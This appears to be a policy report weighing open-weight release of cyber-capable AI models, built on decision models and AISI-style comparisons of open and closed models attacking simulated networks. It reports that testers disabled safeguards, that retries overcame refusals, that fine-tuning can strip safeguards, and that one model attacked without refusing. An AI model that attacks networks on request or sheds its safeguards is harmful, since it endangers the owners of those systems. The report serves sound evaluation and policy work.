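The term m_r is misuse by opportunistic attackers. Δ_r is the sophisticated attackers' lead over defenders, which starts at Δ_0, and the function h converts that lead into harm, with large leads doing disproportionate damage. X_S and X_D change from 0 to 1 when sophisticated attackers and defenders, respectively, get the capability, and q_S and q_D measure how much it helps them. Defenders benefit further when more of them use it, because more maintainers cover more software. This benefit depends on n_r, how widely defensive use reaches, and η, how productive that breadth is.

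Two results follow from the waiting times alone. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D. Immediate release raises group i's expected capability t̄ years later by q_i e^(−λ_i t̄), because it helps only those who would still have been waiting. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70. If the model is equally useful to both sides, release adds 0.39 units to sophisticated adversaries' expected capability at one year and 0.50 to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes, gain nearly a full unit.

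Release can help adversaries more than defenders. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, it adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders, who would mostly have found a substitute anyway. At the other extreme, a state already has an adequate substitute, and withholding the model leaves its capability unchanged. Commey would then consider control justified only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits it takes away.

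### One rate that flips the decision

In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises linearly with capability, Commey proves that there is at most one threshold for λ_S, with control better below it and publication better above it. There is no threshold if opportunistic misuse is severe enough to make control better at every rate, or if benefits are large enough to make publication better at every rate.

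The table compares safeguarded publication (O_g) with controlled access (C) using Commey's baseline values, which are illustrative assumptions. The calculation also assumes that a unit of capability does as much harm when used by an attacker as it prevents when used by a defender. The entries are the effects of publishing, in normalised units per year, and only λ_S changes between the columns.

| Effect of publishing instead of controlling | λ_S = 0.2 (average wait 5 years) | λ_S = 0.95 (average wait about 1 year) |
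|---|---|---|
| More capability for sophisticated adversaries | −0.700 | −0.296 |
| More capability for defenders | +0.606 | +0.606 |
| More opportunistic misuse | −0.211 | −0.211 |
| Other benefits | +0.260 | +0.260 |
| Losses that cannot be reversed | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| Net effect | −0.178 | +0.226 |

Withholding denies sophisticated adversaries much more if they would otherwise wait five years on average than if they would wait only one, so control is the better choice in the first case and publication in the second. The choice changes at a λ_S of about 0.39, an average wait of roughly two years and seven months. A higher rate for defenders favors control. With λ_S still at 0.95, control becomes the better choice again once λ_D passes about 2.6, because defenders who find a substitute within five months lose little from the restriction.

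Commey also compared all four policies in a version of the model where harm rises faster as the attackers' lead grows. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate safeguarded publication. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since the search covered only windows of up to two years. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, safeguarded publication was best in 43.6%, a defender-first window in 31.3%, control in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%.

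These percentages depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose, and they are not probabilities. Control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Within the main set, control's share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversary substitution, but rose from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse. So in Commey's results, the case for control depends more on how many casual attackers publication brings in than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

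Some of the assumptions are hard to accept. Commey treats the two waiting times as independent, but when another company publishes a comparable model, attackers and defenders can both download it on the same day. With so many Chinese developers publishing weights, this may be one of the most important routes to a substitute. Commey acknowledges that the formal model rules out such common shocks. The formal model also takes the substitution rates as given, although each publication shifts the baseline for the next, as it does with marginal risk.

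Commey also treats access as all or nothing, and whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues for openness, reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results with older open-weight models within weeks of the Claude Mythos announcement. That is evidence that older models can substitute for Mythos in finding flaws, but as Commey points out, a model that can find flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

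### What a head start is worth

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The baseline sets μ at 2.5 a year, so deployment takes nearly five months on average. With λ_S at 0.95, a two-week window like GLM-5.3's would succeed about 9% of the time, and a 168-day window about 58%. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries would sometimes get a substitute first. In a less favourable example from Commey, with μ at 0.5 and λ_S at 4, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time.

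The figure of 168 days comes from *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which models the same decision as a game. The laboratory moves first and chooses how many weeks to give a new model to the defender alone. Each week the defender can attempt one step in finding a flaw, writing a patch, testing it and shipping it. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch. The attacker has fewer steps because an exploit doesn't need testing or adoption by users. The attacker can also work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw it fixes.

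Because the defender's path is longer, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. When Landolt and colleagues moved both players from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely changed. Giving Mythos to the defender 24 weeks early, while the attacker stayed on the older Claude Opus 4.6, brought the frequency back to 0.27. Across the model upgrades they examined, the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations was to give defenders some period of early access.

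The estimate of the window's exact length is not very reliable. The best window fell from 24 weeks to 12 when there was one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and picked one. To estimate the chance that each step succeeds, they had GPT-5.1 simulate five experts converting benchmark results into weekly rates.

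The game's most important assumption is that the attacker stays a generation behind until the window closes, which is equivalent to setting λ_S to zero in Commey's notation. The game therefore estimates the value of a head start that lasts, while Commey's formula gives the probability that it will last.

Both calculations also depend on defenders deploying fixes, and Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* reports that people have found flaws faster since Mythos but have not fixed them faster. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much of the most important software people can fix with months of private access, and what will never get fixed. A longer window does not protect against attacks on flaws that nobody will ever fix.

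### Why the release-date gap does not reveal the rates

Commey says the release-date gap, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking in July 2026, is a different quantity from the adversaries' waiting time. The gap records when a comparable model's weights became public, which is only one way to get a substitute. An attacker who steals or distils a closed model need not wait for that date, and a small defender may still be unable to use the public model long after it. Moonshot's guidance for Kimi K3, for instance, recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

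The gap is also a single number, while the argument turns on a comparison between two groups. A gap of six months is compatible with attackers getting a substitute in one month and defenders in two years, or the reverse. And having a model is not the same as having a working attack or an installed patch. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
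2. how long different defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
4. how many attackers could act only because of easy public access, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra defensive work wider participation produces, and whether attack or protection costs more;
6. how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay inside the defender's own systems.

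Better records would help with some of these. Commey proposes recording when each model was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published and when particular groups started using it. The first three dates are easy to find. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, while Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3. Only the dates of use would show which groups had to wait.

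### Judging a model by its most capable user

Developers can test one of Commey's inputs before release, namely how much a model would help a sophisticated adversary. If the weights will be published, Tse and colleagues would measure this by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them by fine-tuning, regardless of how the model behaves as released. For a closed model, they would let the developer assess the system as customers use it, with its safeguards in place.

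This is why their framework sets a lower threshold for open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model becomes too dangerous at a score of 60 on a hacking test. If fine-tuning adds ten points, an open model that scores 50 at release can reach 60 after someone fine-tunes it. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold below 50 to allow for wider, unsupervised use. A developer that has already tested a fine-tuned version should adjust only for that wider use, because its test score already includes the ten points. The framework gives no figure for the size of that adjustment.

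It has developers weigh four inputs together: the deployment environment (E), the threat source (T), the enabling capability (C) and societal resilience (R). A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Developers can estimate capability by fine-tuning a model, editing its weights or merging it with another, and then testing the result. These estimates are uncertain because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some evaluations make safeguards look more durable than they are. Resilience has no comparable test, and no common unit allows developers to compare it with the other three inputs. Whether a model crosses the threshold is therefore a matter of judgement, and two careful developers could disagree.

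The ease of sharing a stripped model also casts doubt on Commey's baseline assumption, used in the worked example above, that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse even though experts can remove them. If shared copies reduced that deterrence to zero and nothing else changed, the harm from opportunistic misuse in the table would rise from 0.211 to 0.595, and control would be the better choice in both columns. Publication would then be better only if sophisticated adversaries found a substitute within about five months on average.

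Worst-case testing cannot settle the decision alone, because it doesn't show what attackers could already get elsewhere or what defenders would do with the model. Tse and colleagues also ask for marginal-risk comparisons, but those usually concern capability, so a developer would still need to find out who can obtain and run the alternatives.

### Describing the attacker

Zhang argues that testers should decide which attackers they are worried about before they design a test. His taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, 29 in all, and a profile consists of a tier or range of tiers for every attribute.

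One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals who want quick money. They know basic hacking concepts and can build automated workflows around a model. They have between $50,000 and $1 million to spend and at most a week to act. Zhang suggests testing, over several sessions, whether a model speeds up their research on a target and lowers the skill needed for particular attacks. A profile also affects how many attempts testers should allow. AISI used five attempts at a task when it compared open and closed models. That might represent an attacker with little time or money, but a richer one could afford a hundred.

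Two developers can report the same kind of risk while imagining different people if they don't share a description of the attacker. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with little explanation. The coding company Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major publishers of open weights, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly made no such disclosures.

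The tiers are sometimes hard to apply, and two evaluators could easily code the same group differently. Zhang describes the criminals as having intermediate AI skills and rented infrastructure, but in his profile he codes them as advanced, with dedicated infrastructure under their own control.

The evidence behind some tiers is also thin, especially for hacking. Zhang based the money tiers mainly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, supplemented by individual cases and current prices. For the time tiers, he combined records of how long terrorists spent planning with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before detection (a median of fourteen days in 2025). He acknowledges that these measure different phases of an attack and uses them only as rough proxies. Neither measures how long a group using AI would spend preparing.

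A completed profile describes a possible attacker, but not how many such groups there are or how likely they are to try. It could still help with Commey's missing rates, because a group's money, skills and infrastructure limit the routes it can take to a substitute, but someone would still have to find out how long those routes take.

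## Tests of released models against closed ones

Since 2025, CAISI and AISI have measured how far several open-weight models get when told to break into a system, running closed models on the same tasks for comparison. The best open models have stayed some months behind the best closed ones, but they have improved quickly. In December 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on simulated network attacks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that was at the frontier in June.

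### Where open models stood in late 2025

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, on two hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes both benchmarks. In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit known flaws in 40 web applications. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from hacking competitions, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

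| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 15 percentage points on CVE-Bench and by more than 33 on Cybench. It also trailed Opus 4, which was more than five months older, on both benchmarks. It was much closer to the frontier in general ability. In the same evaluation, it scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.

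The two benchmarks rank the open models differently. Kimi beat gpt-oss by eight points on CVE-Bench but lost to it by more than nine on Cybench, so using only one benchmark would have made the ranking look more settled than it was. Both show large gains for open models in 2025. Between January, when DeepSeek released R1, and November, the best open score in the table nearly doubled on CVE-Bench and tripled on Cybench.

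### Turning scores into months

In its July 2026 study, AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then counted the months between their releases. This gives defenders an estimate of how long open models take to catch up, which a difference in scores doesn't provide. The study covered two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on two kinds of test.

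The first kind of test was a set of 70 narrow cyber tasks. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

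GLM-5.2 kept up at all four difficulty levels, but the top level has only eight tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change the average there by 12.5 percentage points. The evidence for the overall match is stronger. When AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with twenty times as many tokens, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The second kind of test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Each model attempted it ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out.

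In the published gap of four to seven months, four is GLM-5.2's lag on short tasks and seven is its lag on long attacks, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate. It describes the best open model of the time rather than an average for open models, since V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

The method is also coarse, because closed models come out at intervals and someone has to judge which one is the nearest match. If GLM-5.2 had gone a little further on The Last Ones, its nearest match might have been Opus 4.6, and its lag there would have dropped from nearly seven months to four. The 2025 figure of six to ten months comes from AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September that year.

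### Why a steady gap still means more capable open models

Suppose the best open model always trails the best closed one by g months. Its ability A at time t is then what the closed frontier could do g months before:

A_open(t) = A_closed(t − g)

If open models trail closed ones by a constant number of months, any jump in the capability of the best closed models reaches downloadable models after that lag. AISI wrote in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while open models had become more capable. These two findings are consistent because some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen in closed models came in the spring of 2026.

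The gap between open and closed models can shrink in months without open models getting any closer in ability. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that a model can finish with 80% reliability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. If the length doubles every d months, closed models with a lead of g months can finish tasks 2^(g/d) times as long as open models can. With a doubling time of eight months, a lead of six to ten months means tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

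This calculation is rough because the doubling times and the gaps come from different sets of tests. Still, the narrowing that AISI reported in July looks less like open developers catching up, given how much faster the whole field was moving. The shorter gap is bad for defenders either way, because they must prepare for more in less time.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3, the next open model, seemed to be falling behind the top American models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in the week after its launch, before Moonshot published the weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes did not name.

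ExploitBench awards partial credit, so its percentage scores don't show how often a model gains control of the target. According to Epoch AI, a model earns one point for each capability it reaches on a flaw, up to sixteen, and gets all sixteen if it achieves arbitrary code execution, which gives the attacker that control. Kimi K3's score corresponds to about five points per flaw. It did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. A model that can reliably crash the browser but get no further is of little use to someone who wants to take over a computer.

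On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Without that run, its average would have been about step 15. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

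Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on general benchmarks than on these tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a rival that distilled Claude would collect few good examples of exploit writing. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot gave the model little hacking material to train on. If distillation is the explanation, closed developers' filters slow the spread of hacking ability as well as blocking individual customers, a benefit that the usual arguments about safeguards leave out.

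The institutes acknowledged that the test was narrow. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which covers 41 flaws, all in one browser engine.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. By then AISI had built harder ranges, partly because so many models could complete The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ranges AISI used to compare the new model with Claude Mythos 5.

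Doing Life simulates a small company that has followed basic security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and network traffic is cryptographically signed. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no credentials and can get in only through a vulnerable website that the designers left exposed. The machines in this version also have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges.

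Zero Energy is the hardest range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design has been through a security review and that has no deliberately planted route to compromise. A model that compromises the network has therefore found a route its designers did not plant.

Both models had the same software tools and could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit in July. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as released. The table shows how many attempts ended in a complete attack, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

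| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95% interval | Claude Mythos 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0–26% | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |

On Doing Life, Kimi got to step 20 on average and Mythos 5 to step 19. Mythos 5's best attempt at the advanced version came within two steps of finishing.

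Kimi refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that it had no need to jailbreak or modify the model. In the July study, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some reverse-engineering tasks, though a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals. How easily people can strip safeguards from published weights matters less for a model that will attack a network when asked. But a range is a simulated exercise, so the result doesn't settle how Kimi would respond to a user who named a real victim.

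A week earlier, AISI had reported that the best closed models were already well ahead of both models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that the two OpenAI models, with safeguards disabled, completed the range in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all twelve of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start, so its success rate might have been lower on the network as designed.

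### What ten runs can show

Kimi's three successes against the other model's two are no evidence that Kimi is better at completing Doing Life. If both models had a one-in-four chance of completing it on each run, their totals over ten runs each would still differ by at least one success about four times in five.

Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a confidence interval of 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. Kimi's true rate could be anywhere in that range, and Mythos 5's interval overlaps most of it. The results are therefore consistent with Kimi succeeding a third as often as Mythos 5, or several times as often. AISI's word "comparably" is fair if readers don't take it to mean "equally". The similar average number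 of steps is probably better evidence of a match than the number of completed attacks.

AISI would need nearly 300 runs of each model to reliably tell a true success rate of 20% from one of 30%. The Kimi runs would cost about $12,000 if each cost as much as the successful ones did, which is not a large sum for a government institute.

Small samples can still show large differences. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives an interval of 74% to 100%, far above the 0% to 26% for Kimi and Mythos 5. A head start might explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. The difference is also clear on the 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of them, which gives an upper limit of about 9%, while the strongest models averaged 49%. Its result on The Last Ones is less clear. Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten, compared with six in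 ten for one of the best closed models, and this difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06 on Fisher's exact test). The difference of more than eleven steps in the averages makes the conclusion convincing.

This uncertainty also affects the release-date gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published the weights, which matter more for misuse, nearly five months after it. But Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks built by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%. Ten runs are too few to distinguish two models that close together. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if Kimi was at the older model's level, the gap to the publication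 of Kimi's weights was about seven months. Both figures fit AISI's range of four to seven months, but the longer gap would give defenders much more time.

The intervals also cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same network, so they don't show how either model would do on a different one. To estimate that, AISI would need to test more networks rather than add runs. In July AISI gave this limitation as its reason for treating the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, though it said its other ranges produced broadly consistent results.

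### Are open models worse at long attacks?

The July results suggested that open models might lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on The Last Ones, and the difference was larger for V4-Pro. If open developers could copy individual skills but not the ability to carry a plan through dozens of steps, the longer lag would be the relevant one for real intrusions.

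GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI pointed out that testers cannot tell from a record of steps whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The distinction matters for forecasting because general improvements in AI agents would fix the second problem without any training on hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is evidence against a lasting weakness. It kept up with Mythos 5 on both Doing Life ranges, which require long sequences of actions against a better-protected network than The Last Ones. The other weakness, writing exploits, was where Kimi K3 did worst, and it may remain. As Faisal notes, the December comparison did not test exploit development. A model can get a long way through a corporate network with stolen passwords and badly configured accounts, and may never need to write a browser exploit.

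### Whether the tests underrate open models

AISI admits that it probably underestimated the open models slightly in July, and it is unclear how much more a determined attacker could get out of them. The token limit may be part of the problem, because a model that uses many tokens on each step runs out sooner, so its score partly depends on how many tokens it uses. On the narrow tasks, the much larger limit made no difference to the comparison. A larger limit might have changed the comparison on the ranges, since *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still improving when models reached 100 million tokens. But the limit held back closed models too, and raising it might have helped them just as much.

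A more serious concern is that an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune them for hacking and build tools around the model's quirks. AISI did neither, so its scores for open models are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what someone could eventually get from them. Users of closed models have fewer such options, and most of them cannot turn off the safeguards as the testers could. Open models therefore probably lag behind what a criminal could get from a closed model by less than the tests measured. There may be no lag at all for someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would never approve, because the open model is the first one with this level of ability that the person can use.

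Nearly saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum, could make open models look better than they are, because a large difference in ability produces a small difference in scores. Epoch AI found that this had made GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look alike. After it added newer and harder benchmarks, Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. An open model that seems to have caught up on an old benchmark may therefore still be behind. Zero Energy is useful because without it AISI could not have shown how far the newest closed models were ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

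### What an attack costs

On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use each developer's advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. Limiting the per-task comparison to tasks that both models always solved also probably removes the hardest ones.

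AISI's comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed sum of money. One Opus run on The Last Ones costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. Repeated attempts can make up for a lot of unreliability. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, seven attempts give it about an even chance of at least one success, and 22 give it a 90% chance. Repetition doesn't help a model that always fails at the same step, so V4-Pro's low price is worth more on short tasks than on long attacks.

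Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in the December test cost an average of about $42 each, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. An attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost the same, a completed attack would cost $140 on Doing Life, at a success rate of three in ten, and $420 on the advanced version, at one in ten. The confidence interval for the Doing Life success rate gives a range of about $65 to $630. All of these sums are trivial for a criminal group.

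Closed models can also be cheap to run. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in computing. The main advantage of an open model for an attacker is access that no company controls, but that may cost more than the test prices suggest. An attacker paying $42 a run is still using a hosting company that can close the account. To avoid that, the attacker would have to rent or buy a cluster of processors, which makes sense only for a group that plans to use the model heavily.

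### The British forecast for 2027

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their networks, expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027 with the closed frontier of December 2026. Martin reports that AISI cited this assessment alongside its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The assessment is consistent with adding four to seven months to 1 December, when AISI published the Zero Energy results, which gives a date between April and the start of July 2027.

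Such an extrapolation would have been hard to defend in July. AISI warned then that the gap it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring, and Kimi K3's poor results the same month gave some reason to doubt that they would. Kimi K3.1 Pro then reached roughly the level of the Mythos models within the usual time, at least on network attacks. That makes the forecast more credible, although it is only one case of an open model catching up after a large jump. The forecast also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their strongest models, and Webster observed that Beijing has not settled its policy.

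If the NCSC is right, by the end of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can break, without human help, into a network that specialists have reviewed and believed to be secure. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable more state and non-state groups to break into systems. After the Zero Energy results, the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin, which is sensible advice even if such models arrive a year later than forecast.

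### From a simulated network to a real one

The newer ranges, like The Last Ones, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Doing Life ranges do have antivirus software, which both models worked around, but their designers deliberately left a route through each one. According to Faisal, the networks also lack the cloud services that many real companies depend on. AISI cautioned, in a passage Martin quotes, that "Neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

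The lack of defenders matters less for comparing models than for judging the danger. Open and closed models both face an undefended network, so the gap between them should remain on a defended one unless one model is much easier to detect. But a 30% success rate on Doing Life is not an estimate of the chance that Kimi would get into a particular real company of the same size. The rate might be far lower on a guarded network, or higher on one that falls short of the basic guidance.

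Being caught would also make repeated attempts less useful. A failed attempt in a range uses some tokens and the next one starts afresh, but in a real company it may leave traces that lead the security team to close the way in. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can get around this by moving on to the next. With a 30% chance at each of ten similar, unwatched networks, the chance of getting into at least one is 97%. Low success rates are therefore more reassuring to the owner of one network than to a government responsible for thousands.

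Even a perfect score on AISI's ranges would cover only the intrusion. Criminals also have to choose a victim worth attacking, turn access into money and avoid arrest, and a state agency may want to stay hidden for years. The ranges also do not measure how many groups would use an open model to try attacks they had not managed or bothered with before, which depends on the people involved.

The scores are also almost entirely about attack. Of the fifteen or so cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected in June 2026, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM focused explicitly on defence. In it, models use reports about known threats to write rules for detecting intruders. Epoch AI also reported that the best models had nearly saturated every benchmark it found for discovering flaws in source code, the skill that defenders and attackers most obviously share. A developer cannot tell from these tests whether a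 release would help defenders more than attackers, because nobody has measured defensive skills nearly as well as offensive ones.

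## Developers' experiments before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it and still change the weights or keep them private. Three developers have published accounts of what they did at this stage. OpenAI tried to make its own model as dangerous as it could, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, and the American company Reflection AI compared its model with open models that were already available.

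### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers publishing weights used to estimate possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates measure the model as released, while a determined attacker will alter it first. OpenAI, where they worked, was preparing to publish gpt-oss, and they wanted to know how capable such an attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model at hacking or at helping with biological weapons, and whether the altered model would exceed what existing models could already do.

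OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using the training system behind the company's own reasoning models. One altered version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. This made no difference to its hacking, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. So they gave another version extra practice on capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles like those in Cybench. They then tested it on harder challenges that it had not seen and on five simulated networks.

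The extra practice barely helped, raising the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. The final score was three percentage points below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model, o3 included, completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints sometimes helped, but the model card reports no successes even with hints.

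Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

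The developers attributed the small effect to weaknesses that had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. It had already been trained extensively to work independently, so it is not surprising that more hacking practice didn't fix these problems.

If that explanation is right, the result may not apply to newer models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model kept track of an attack over long sessions and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. Hacking practice could add much more to a model without the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. OpenAI's method is a good one for other developers to copy, but its reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss.

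### From the result to the release

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" level of capability, at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level for both biology and hacking. Because the altered gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, Wallace and colleagues inferred that it was below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. The results were one factor in the decision to publish.

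For biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether it would advance what open models could do. On most tests, at least one of the three came close to it. They altered only gpt-oss, so the comparison favoured it and, if anything, exaggerated how much it would add.

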